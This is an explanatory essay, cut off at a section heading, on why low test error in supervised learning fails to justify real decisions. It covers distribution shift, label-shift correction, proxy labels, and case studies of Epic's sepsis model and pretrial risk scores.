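# Where supervised learning falls short in real decisions: shifted data, proxy targets, error as utility, and ignored interventions

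## What supervised learning guarantees, and the four premises a decision adds

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program uses past cases to learn a rule that predicts one recorded fact about a case from other facts about it. The fact to be predicted is known for the past cases but not for the new ones the rule is applied to. Email providers use supervised learning to filter spam, banks to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse.

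Public institutions now use such rules to make decisions about people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives where judges consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It describes similar tools for identifying students who may drop out and for sorting jobseekers awaiting help. Developers mostly benchmark these tools on predictive accuracy, and no mechanism holds anyone accountable for what happens to the defendant or the student afterwards. Predictive accuracy is still useful, and we can state exactly what it guarantees.

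### Training and testing

Each past case pairs features, *x*, with a label, *y*. The features are the program's inputs, such as a patient's age, diagnoses and earlier admissions. The label is the recorded value the program has to predict. A model is a function *f* that turns features into a prediction *f(x)*, and a loss function scores how bad a prediction is, given the true label. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate.

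Training is a search. The developer picks a family of functions (straight-line rules, decision trees, neural networks) and the computer looks for the member with the smallest average loss on the *n* training cases:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the standard name for this, empirical risk minimisation. The risk is the average loss over the whole population, R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], which nobody can compute because nobody has data on the whole population. Developers usually train on a smoother substitute for the zero-one loss, because minimising that loss directly is computationally intractable in general, even for linear rules. They still report the error rate.

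A low loss on the training cases doesn't show that a model will predict new cases well. A program that stored every training case in a table and looked up the answers would score perfectly on those cases but have no way to predict a new one. Neural networks can do much the same. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave every picture in a standard image collection a random label. The network still fitted all the training labels without error, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures. So developers keep back some labelled cases, the test set, and score the finished model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

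### The guarantee

The trick works under the assumption that all the cases, in training, in testing and in the population of interest, are independent draws from one probability distribution (usually abbreviated "i.i.d."). Picking voters uniformly at random from the full electoral roll would satisfy this assumption. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* acknowledges that populations change over time and can be hard even to define, and that learning theory largely sets these problems aside.

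Now take a model that is already fixed, and *n* fresh test cases that played no part in building it. Each test case is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability R(f), and the test error R_T(f) is the share of tosses that came up that way. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far such a share can stray from the true probability:

P( |R_T(f) − R(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

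Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives a margin of √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So if a model errs on 6% of 10,000 fresh cases, its true error rate is between roughly 4.6% and 7.4%, at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure. If many people each drew a test set of this size, at most about one in twenty would measure an error rate more than 1.4 points from the true one.

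The margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times the data. Published figures for the required sample size differ a little with the form of the bound. To estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, the two-sided bound above needs about 18,400 cases. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gives roughly 15,000 because it uses a bound that limits deviations in only one direction. The usual normal approximation needs 10,000 at most.

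The bound requires remarkably little. It holds for any distribution, and for a straight-line rule as well as a network with billions of parameters. In a standard classical guarantee based on the training error alone, the margin grows with √(p/n), where *p* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of training cases. That bound is uninformative once a model has more parameters than training cases, as neural networks normally do. The held-out test avoids this problem by measuring error on cases the model wasn't trained on.

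The result is also narrow because it concerns an average over the whole distribution. It does not determine the error rate for any one person, and it is less precise for any one group. If 500 of the 10,000 test patients belong to a minority group, the margin of error for that group alone is about 6 percentage points.

"Fixed" and "fresh" both matter too. A developer who scores twenty models on one test set, all of them chosen beforehand, need only widen the margin from 1.4 to about 1.8 points to cover all twenty at once. But test scores can be much less reliable when the developer looks at each one before building the next model, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives an example: generate *k* models that guess yes or no at random, keep those that happened to beat 50% on the test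 set, and take their majority vote. The vote can beat chance on the test set by an amount of order √(k/n), but it does no better than chance on new cases.

### Reading postcodes

Supervised learning developed on handwriting recognition, which remains about the best example of a task that suits it. In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner and collected 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs used their data to train a program on 40 of the writers and test it on the other 10, possibly the first use of a train-test split. The program got about 60% of the characters wrong. The US Postal Service later released 7,291 images of digits for training and 2,007 for testing, enough test images to estimate an error rate to within about 3 percentage points. MNIST, the best-known collection, followed with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.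 On its 1999 leaderboard, a simple linear classifier misread 12% of the test digits and the best neural-network system misread 0.7%.

In the government data used to build MNIST, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students, whose handwriting differed. The makers of MNIST mixed the two sources before splitting them again, so they partly created the single distribution that the guarantee assumes. Researchers then reused the 10,000 test images for two decades, which ought to be a worst case for reuse. Yet *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites a check by Yadav and Bottou, who scored models on a new MNIST test set and observed no overfitting.

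Sense About Science USA uses the post office as its example of a user who wants good predictions, in this case of handwritten digits, and has no interest in how the individual pixels produce them. A low test error is nearly all a postmaster needs to know for this job, for four reasons. First, next month's envelopes come from much the same public as last month's. Second, the label is the digit the writer meant, which is what the sorter needs, and a clerk can usually check it by looking. Third, although some misread digits send a letter further astray than others, the number of errors is a decent measure of the harm. Fourth, the code determines the bin, and nobody's handwriting changes because a machine read it.

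### Lipton's mismatch

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, has argued since 2016 that most consequential uses are unlike this. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he set out to explain why people ask for models they can understand. Every common test of a supervised model needs only its predictions and the true labels. If users who already have the test scores still want something more, Lipton reasoned, the scores must be missing something they care about. He concluded that the demand for interpretability arises when test performance doesn't reflect the real consequences of deployment.

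The paper gives several ways for that to happen. A medical researcher may want causes, as with smoking and cancer, while the training objective rewards any correlation that lowers the error. An employer wants hiring to be productive, ethical and lawful, but only productivity is easy to quantify. Shoppers' tastes change from day to day. Acting on a model's predictions may also change the environment it learned from. Lipton's example of this, from Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the score to decide who could wait would take away the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

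In an essay for a broader readership from the same period, Lipton made the complaint more bluntly, writing that supervised learning does not prescribe any action. Suppose a model predicts five-year survival from a cancer patient's features and the drug the patient received. Giving each new patient the drug with the highest predicted survival is a rule that the user adds. The model does not include the reasons doctors gave a drug to some patients and not others, and the theory does not cover what happens when the drug goes to people who would not previously have received it. Lipton acknowledged that such worries seem remote for speech recognition, and still called supervised learning the most practically useful tool available.

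The 2019 talk *Fairness & Interpretability in Machine Learning and the Dangers of Solutionism* compressed all this into one sentence of its abstract. Real tasks, according to Lipton, "rarely fit neatly into the supervised learning contract", the contract being the set-up described above, in which low average error on new cases from the same source is what counts as success. The abstract lists four failures of fit. Real data deviates from the training distribution. Training targets are often weak surrogates for what people want. Error is seldom the right measure of utility. And the framework ignores interventions, although predictions typically drive decisions. (Lipton also doubted that so-called fair or interpretable algorithms would repair the damage.)

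Later writers made similar lists. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023), which is about public services, names five problems: shifting distributions, biased labels, data shaped by past decisions, competing objectives, and human decision-makers who may overrule the model. Liu and colleagues take Lipton's last point furthest. They argue that an institution that adopts a predictive model has changed its policy, intentionally or not, and should evaluate the change as it would any other policy.

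### From a low error to a good decision

Lipton's four complaints are easier to examine as missing steps in an argument. Suppose, for example, that a hospital runs an extra-care programme that gives its sickest patients weekly calls from a nurse, help with medicines and quicker appointments. The hospital can't easily observe need for care, but it has records of spending, so it trains a model to predict which patients will be among the costliest tenth next year. The model misclassifies 6% of 10,000 held-out patients. The hospital decides to offer a place to everyone the model flags, and the manager cites the 6% error rate to defend the decision.

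That defence runs from a statement about predictions to a statement about actions. In the terms of Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictions and Decision Theory* (2021), a set of lecture notes, a decision problem has a set of possible actions, some information available beforehand, a state of the world that the decision-maker does not control, and a strategy that assigns an action to each piece of information. To say that one strategy is better than another takes one more ingredient, a utility: a number for how good each action turns out to be in each state. The test set measured the first quantity below, and the hospital's patients depend on the second:

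measured: E_P[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

wanted: E_Q[ u(a(X), H) ]

Here *P* is the distribution the hospital's records were drawn from, and *Q* is the distribution of the patients it will see once the programme is running. *Y* is the spending label, and *H* is the patient's actual health. The action *a(X)* is whether to enrol the patient, and *u* is the utility of that action. The two lines share almost no symbols, so the manager needs four premises to get from one to the other.

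1. The cases in use come from the training distribution. Next year's patients must resemble a fresh draw from the same population as the patients on file. If so, the 6% carries over to them.

2. The label is what the decision-maker cares about. The hospital wants to find the patients in greatest need, and the model looks for expensive ones. If these are the same people, a 6% error about spending is also a 6% error about need.

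3. The loss ranks mistakes as the decision-maker would. Zero-one loss charges the same for a place wasted on someone who would have been fine as for a gravely ill patient whom the programme passed over. Grant the premise, and a model with 5% error is better for the hospital than one with 6%, whichever mistakes make up the two totals.

4. The prediction settles which action is best, and acting on it does not undo it. The patients heading for a bad year must be the ones whom a weekly call from a nurse would help, and help more than it would help others. Enrolling them must also leave the model's predictions as reliable as before. The two halves sit awkwardly together, since the whole purpose of the programme is to change how those patients' year turns out.

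The postmaster can assume all four premises with almost no argument. The hospital manager has to argue for each of them, and a bigger test set would not help. A million held-out patients would cut the sampling margin from 1.4 points to 0.14 but leave every premise as doubtful as before, because all of the test patients come from the old records, with the old label, scored by the old loss, under the care that the hospital gave before it had a model. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, make this criticism of current practice for the first premise. They want evaluation to cover all the populations that might have produced the training data and all those for which someone might want predictions.

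The hospital's decisions may still be good even if a premise is false. Spending might be a crude measure of need and still pick out mostly the right people, and a population can change in ways that don't affect the model's errors. But the manager can no longer cite the 6% as the reason for confidence in those decisions, and has to find out how large the gap is. The evidence for that is outside the test set, in the charts of newly arrived patients, in clinicians' judgements of how serious a missed case is, and above all in a comparison of similar patients with and without the programme.

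## Distribution shift: when the cases in use differ from the training data

The hospital manager's first assumption was that next year's patients come from the same distribution as the old records. If the new distribution q(x, y) differs from the old distribution p(x, y), the 6% error rate may be roughly right or useless, depending on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Three ways a distribution can change

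A joint distribution can be split into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each kind of case is, and p(y | x) is the chance of each label for a case with given features. In the other split, p(y) is the base rate of each label, and p(x | y) describes what cases with that label look like. Each standard type of shift changes one factor and leaves the other factor in the same split fixed.

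Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature. If the hospital opens a clinic in a retirement town, it will see more people in their eighties, but an 80-year-old with a given set of diagnoses may be just as likely to run up high bills as before.

Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Flu is far more common in January than in August, but it causes the same fever and cough in both months. The chance that a coughing patient has flu therefore rises in winter.

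Under concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes, so the correct label for the same features changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the name for the same fizzy drink depends on the region. As a rule of thumb, the textbook suggests assuming covariate shift when the features cause the label, and label shift when the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms.

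### Why nothing is guaranteed without an assumption

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs with 6% error, and overnight everyone starts to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". People upload the same photographs as before, so q(x) = p(x), but every label has flipped, so q(y | x) = 1 − p(y | x). The classifier's error is now 94%, and nobody could discover this from the new photographs alone. Any method that uses only old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones has to give the same answer whether or not the labels have flipped, so its answer is wrong in at least one of the two situations.

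The difficulty in the cat example is general. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even an analyst who knew the training distribution p(x, y) and the new input distribution q(x) perfectly, as if both datasets were infinite, could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases only if some further assumption fixed q(y | x) uniquely. But anyone who knew q(y | x) could build the best possible predictor for the new cases from scratch. So in general, finding out how well the old model is doing is as hard as finding the ideal replacement. No single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, because each one rests on an assumption, whether or not its inventors state it.

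### Reweighting old cases under covariate shift

If the shift is a covariate shift, q(y | x) equals p(y | x), and the old records can supply it. The model's risk in use is then a sum over all combinations of features and label:

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) p(y | x) loss(f(x), y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

R_Q(f) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) p(y | x) loss(f(x), y) = E_P[ w(X) loss(f(X), Y) ], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

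The right-hand side is an average over the old distribution, so the hospital can estimate it from patients whose outcomes it already knows, weighting each one by w(x). This method is called importance weighting. Suppose the hospital's model errs on 4% of patients under 65 and 12% of those 65 or over, and three-quarters of the original patients were under 65, so the average error is 6%. At the new clinic, 60% of patients are 65 or over. Each older patient in the test set gets a weight of 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, each younger one a weight of 0.40/0.75 = 0.53, and the weighted error is 8.8%. The hospital can also use these weights in training to find the model with the lowest weighted loss.

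With hundreds of features, nobody knows p(x) or q(x), but the formula needs only their ratio. Dive into Deep Learning estimates it by training a second classifier on equal numbers of old and new cases to tell which are new. This classifier ignores the outcomes, so the new cases need no labels. If it gives a case an 80% chance of being new, such cases are about four times as common in the new data as in the old, and the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

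Importance weighting fails when the new setting contains cases that the old data lacked. The textbook's writers once advised a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had plenty of samples from sick patients but few from healthy older men, so it collected blood from university students to serve as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet or other factors unrelated to the disease, but the test would have to distinguish sick older men from healthy ones. A healthy 70-year-old had practically no counterpart in the training data, so p(x) was close to zero and his weight close to infinite. Weighting therefore couldn't correct the mismatch, and the company had wasted a good deal of money.

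Large finite weights also make the estimate less precise. A standard approximation divides the number of test cases by the average squared weight to give the equivalent number of unweighted cases. In the clinic example, 10,000 test patients are equivalent to about 6,000. If only 5% of the old patients had been 65 or over, each of them would count twelve times, and the 10,000 would be equivalent to about 1,400. Practitioners often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. In training, weights may also have little effect on a neural network large enough to fit every training case, since a loss close to zero stays close to zero when multiplied by a weight.

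A model can fail on new cases even when they look like the old ones overall. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a constructed problem in which covariate shift holds and the two sets of inputs are close by a standard measure, yet the best classifier for the old data fails completely on the new. This could happen if the old cases were the even numbers on a line, all labelled 1, and the new cases were the odd numbers, all labelled 0. A single fixed rule would label both sets correctly, and both would be spread over the same stretch of the line, but a model trained on the even numbers would have no examples labelled 0.

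### Base rates and the correction for label shift

Label shift can make a test's positive results much less reliable while leaving its error rate almost unchanged. For example, suppose a test has 80% sensitivity (it is positive for 80% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it is negative for 90% of people who don't). Its developers try it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. A family doctor then uses it in a practice where 2% of patients have it.

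| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 20 |
| Ill and positive | 160 | 16 |
| Healthy and positive | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positives who are ill | 67% | 14% |
| Overall error rate | 12% | 10.2% |

The test is as accurate as before on both ill and healthy people. But healthy people now outnumber ill ones by 49 to 1, and a tenth of the healthy people test positive. A doctor who still assumes, from experience in the clinic, that two in three positives are real will be wrong about most patients who test positive. The overall error rate has fallen slightly, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the problem.

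If the doctor knows the new prevalence, the correction is simple. The derivation is the same as for covariate shift, except that the weights depend on the label: w(y) = q(y)/p(y). Each ill patient in the clinic's data gets a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 and each healthy one 0.98/0.80 = 1.225, which changes the estimated error from 12% to 10.2%.

If the doctor doesn't know the prevalence, the test results themselves can reveal it. This is the idea of Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, the first of whom is the same Lipton who complained about the supervised learning contract. Let π be the unknown share of ill patients. The share of positive results, μ, has to be

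μ = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (μ − 0.1)/0.7

If 11.4% of the family doctor's patients test positive, then π = 0.014/0.7 = 2%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives linear equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class-j cases that the model assigns to class i, measured on old labelled data. Let μ be the vector of how often the model predicts each class on the new data. Then μ = Cq, where q is the vector of new base rates, so q = C⁻¹μ. The method works even if the model is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as C has an inverse. It also has only as many unknowns as there are classes, which is a major advantage when the inputs are images with a million pixels.

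A weakness of inverting the confusion matrix is that it can amplify small errors in the matrix, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes. If the test's specificity among the family doctor's patients is 89% rather than the assumed 90%, then 12.4% of results will be positive and the formula will put the prevalence at 3.4% instead of 2%. Weaker tests amplify errors more, and a test that is positive equally often for the ill and the healthy makes the formula divide by zero. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an older maximum-likelihood method that avoids the inversion. It treats the model's predicted probabilities as the true ones, so they need to be well calibrated. Neither method can handle a disease that was absent from the old data.

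The same data can support very different conclusions, depending on which kind of shift is assumed. The family doctor has the specialist clinic's labelled records and knows that 11.4% of the new patients test positive. Under label shift, 20 patients in every 1,000 are ill, and 14% of positive results are right. If the shift is instead a covariate shift, with the test result as the only feature, results are as reliable as they were at the clinic, where 67% of positives and 95% of negatives were right. About 123 patients in every 1,000 would then be ill, six times as many. Garg and colleagues give a more general example, in which a method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift must get it wrong under label shift.

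For a disease and its symptoms, label shift is the more sensible guess, but that judgement comes from medical knowledge. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that checking either assumption requires labels from the new setting. Software can test whether the mix of predictions has changed, and the method of Lipton and colleagues includes such a test. If the test detects a change, someone still has to find out what kind of shift caused it.

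Concept shift has no comparable formula. If the task changes abruptly, the developer has to collect new labels and train again. Dive into Deep Learning says that most real tasks change slowly, as when new products replace old ones in advertising, and that developers can often keep up by continuing to train the existing model on recent cases.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, used data from a few hospitals to train a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient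 who doesn't, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and got an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that a patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would need to assess eight patients to find one case.

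Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave several reasons for this drop that don't involve a difference between Michigan's patients and Epic's. Epic had taken its sepsis labels from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores from after the clinician had intervened. The original model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors who had already recognised the infection. Singh said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. Much of the drop may therefore be closer to concept shift than to a change in the patients.

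Better evidence that patients matter comes from nine networked hospitals that ran the same model between 2020 and 2022. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across them. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Label shift alone cannot explain this. The AUC compares pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, so it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, and under pure label shift it would have been the same at all nine hospitals. Patients with the same label must also have differed between hospitals. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other conditions of very sick people. Adjusting the model only for a hospital's own sepsis rate would not have corrected for this.

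*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) supports the Michigan result. It pooled three external studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65. For Epic's model that flags patients nearing the end of life, the AUC fell from 0.89 in Epic's own figures to 0.76 in external studies, and for its readmission model it fell from 0.73 to 0.70. The model for patients whose condition is deteriorating did about as well as Epic reported, at 0.79 compared with 0.80. A developer's figure sometimes holds at other hospitals, but a hospital can't tell from the figure alone whether it will.

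In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which customers can tune on data from their own past patients. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) says that Epic stopped selling the first, one-size-fits-all version after the Michigan study and the press coverage that followed. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

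The new version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned the new version locally. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It is unclear how much of the gain came from local tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method, and no site ran the new version untuned. The alerts were also live during the study and may have influenced the doctors' orders that were used to help define sepsis cases, although sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

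Hospitals need local knowledge to use even the improved model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, MetroHealth in Cleveland had false alarms on 4% of patients without sepsis, and Oregon Health & Science University on 12%. Yet an alert was right less often in Cleveland (20% of the time, against 26% in Oregon), because sepsis was less than a third as common there. Across the four systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

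The second version's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. For the same patients and scores, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they applied. That spread is nearly as wide as the one Wong and colleagues observed between hospitals.

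### Risk scores in Cook County

Courts face a similar problem with the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or commit a new crime. The non-profit Arnold Ventures built it from cases in about 300 US jurisdictions, hoping it would be accurate everywhere. Wang and colleagues write that in some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of that in the training data, so the detention thresholds are badly off and courts detain too many people.

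Their source is The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, a 2019 investigation of Cook County, Illinois, which makes a narrower comparison, limited to defendants with the tool's highest risk score for violence. In the training data, 7% of these defendants were arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. In Cook County, fewer than 1% of those released between October 2017 and December 2018 were charged with one. The Appeal calls the local rate more than ten times lower, although the rounded figures show only that it was at least seven times lower. Among defendants with the top score for risk of any new crime, the rate of new crimes was 24% in Cook County and 55% in the training data.

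These figures don't isolate a change in the base rate, because the training data counted arrests and the county counted charges. Courts also release different shares of defendants (96% in New Jersey, 84% in Cook County, 69% in Kentucky), and nobody can observe what the people kept in jail would have done. Even so, the rates vary too much from place to place for one national figure to be useful. In New Jersey, 14% of released defendants in the highest risk category were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 3% of those flagged for violence in Kentucky.

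The score could still rank people to some extent. Flagged defendants in Cook County were about twice as likely as unflagged ones to face a new violent charge, roughly 1% against 0.5%. But a judge deciding on detention needs the absolute risk, and "high risk" is a poor description of 1%. More than half of the county's high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, recommended that jurisdictions regularly recalibrate the scores to local conditions, but said that many don't collect the data to do so. Conditions also change over time, and Logan Koepke of the research group Upturn uses the term "zombie predictions" for scores that overstate risk because their data predates such changes. For example, text-message reminders can cut missed court dates by as much as a quarter, so a score built on data from before the reminders will overstate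 the risk.

### Whether better accuracy carries over

Machine-learning researchers have tested whether a good enough model would cope with these shifts mostly by using benchmarks, which pair a training set with test sets that differ from it in some known way. Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published an influential benchmark, WILDS, in 2021, using shifts that occur in practice. In one of its tasks, Camelyon17, a model learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. A standard network was about 93% accurate at the hospitals it had trained on and 70% accurate at the new one.

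In the same year, John Miller and colleagues published *Accuracy on the Line*, which tested many image classifiers on both ordinary and shifted test sets. When they plotted one score against the other after a simple rescaling, the points often fell close to a straight line. Models lost accuracy under the shift, but those that did better on the ordinary test also did better on the shifted one. This suggested that a developer who wanted a robust model could just pick the one with the highest accuracy on the ordinary test. Miller and colleagues reported exceptions, including Camelyon17, and Damien Teney and colleagues later showed that on some real datasets, higher accuracy on familiar data can go along with lower accuracy on new data.

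The reversal can happen when a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training pictures the waterbirds are over water and the landbirds over land. A model that uses the bird's shape might be right 90% of the time on any background. A model that uses the background scores 95% on the ordinary test and zero on pictures of waterbirds over land. Choosing by the ordinary test would therefore favor the second model. We can expect accuracy to carry over when the features that help on the old data still predict the label in the same way on the new data, and to mislead when some of them are shortcuts that fail there.

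The best support for the hope that models can cope with distribution shift comes from models trained on much broader data. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions. It matched an older network's 76% accuracy on the test for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, without using ImageNet's labelled training pictures. On ObjectNet, where familiar objects appear at odd angles and in odd places, CLIP scored 72% and the older network 33%. Data on that scale include many odd angles, so the shift was smaller for CLIP. Broad training data fill in regions where p(x), the probability of an input, used to be close to zero, but they don't help in this way when p(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the input, changes. A model trained on data from the rest of the country cannot work out from a defendant's file how often similar people face new charges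 in Cook County without local figures.

If accuracy doesn't reliably carry over, it would be useful to predict the loss before anyone has labelled the new cases. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses the model's confidence. Old labelled data gives the confidence level below which the share of cases equals the error rate. For the hospital's model, 6% of patients fall below that level. If 15% of new patients fall below the same level, the predicted error is 15%. In their experiments, this method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. They also point out that it has to fail for some shifts. With the relabelled cats and dogs, for example, the model's confidence would not change, so the method would predict 6% error when the true error was 94%.

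*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of such methods so far, covering ten of them on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it measures how well a method ranks the models by accuracy, using rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. It counts a method as effective above 0.7. The table shows some of the results. The "agreement" method builds on the straight-line pattern and estimates accuracy from how often different models make the same prediction.

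| Dataset | What changes | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and the like | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.932 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs collected afresh | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
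| CelebA | Only blond men, rare in training | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert | One demographic group's chest X-rays | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

Nine of the ten methods work on the artificially corrupted CIFAR pictures, the kind of test that earlier studies mostly relied on. Only four work on a corrupted version of ImageNet, and two on a smaller corrupted version. Most also fail on the table's two medical datasets, Camelyon17 and CheXpert, where the models that the agreement method rated highest tended to be the least accurate. NICO++ is an exception, since nine methods succeed on it despite large changes of background. Yu and colleagues suggest that they succeed because the shift is mostly in p(x) and p(y | x) barely changes, as one would expect from the theory. They trace the failures on groups like CelebA's blond men to shortcuts. Most blond people in the training pictures are women, so models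 confidently classify blond men as not blond.

Broader pretraining helped here too. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, three of the four best methods ranked models more accurately when the models started from CLIP's weights than when they started from ordinary supervised training. A larger architecture made most methods less reliable, though not the confidence threshold. Both architectures are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about those models. Even a perfect rank correlation only helps someone choosing among several models. A hospital with a single model needs to know that model's error rate, which a ranking doesn't provide.

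Labels from the new setting can show how accurate the model is there, whatever kind of shift has taken place, because the Hoeffding bound applies to any fresh random sample, including one from q. If the hospital's staff check the model against 500 randomly chosen patients at the new clinic, they will know its error rate there to within about 6 percentage points. Garg and colleagues object that new labels are often expensive and slow to collect, particularly if the distribution keeps moving. Some institutions still collect them. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's second sepsis model from March to August 2024 with the scores hidden from clinicians, and compared the scores with patients' outcomes before considering whether to use the model in care.

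## Proxy targets: when the label is not the thing that matters

A hospital that checks its model against 500 patients at the new clinic learns how well the model predicts spending there. But it can't use spending records from any clinic to test the manager's second assumption, that the patients who cost the most are those in greatest need.

Social scientists use the word "construct" for what a decision-maker cares about, such as health need, criminal behaviour or success in a job. A proxy target is a recorded value that developers use as the label because they have no record of the construct. Liu and colleagues say the record can be missing either because nobody can fully observe the construct, as with criminal behaviour, or because measuring it is possible but faces practical barriers, as with a detailed assessment of hospital patients' needs.

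Developers choose the proxy before training starts, and that choice can matter more than anything they do afterwards. When the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims, its label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) discusses this case and that of St George's Medical School, whose admissions program learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. A program can reproduce a school's past decisions almost perfectly and still be bad at identifying future doctors.

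### Noise and systematic error

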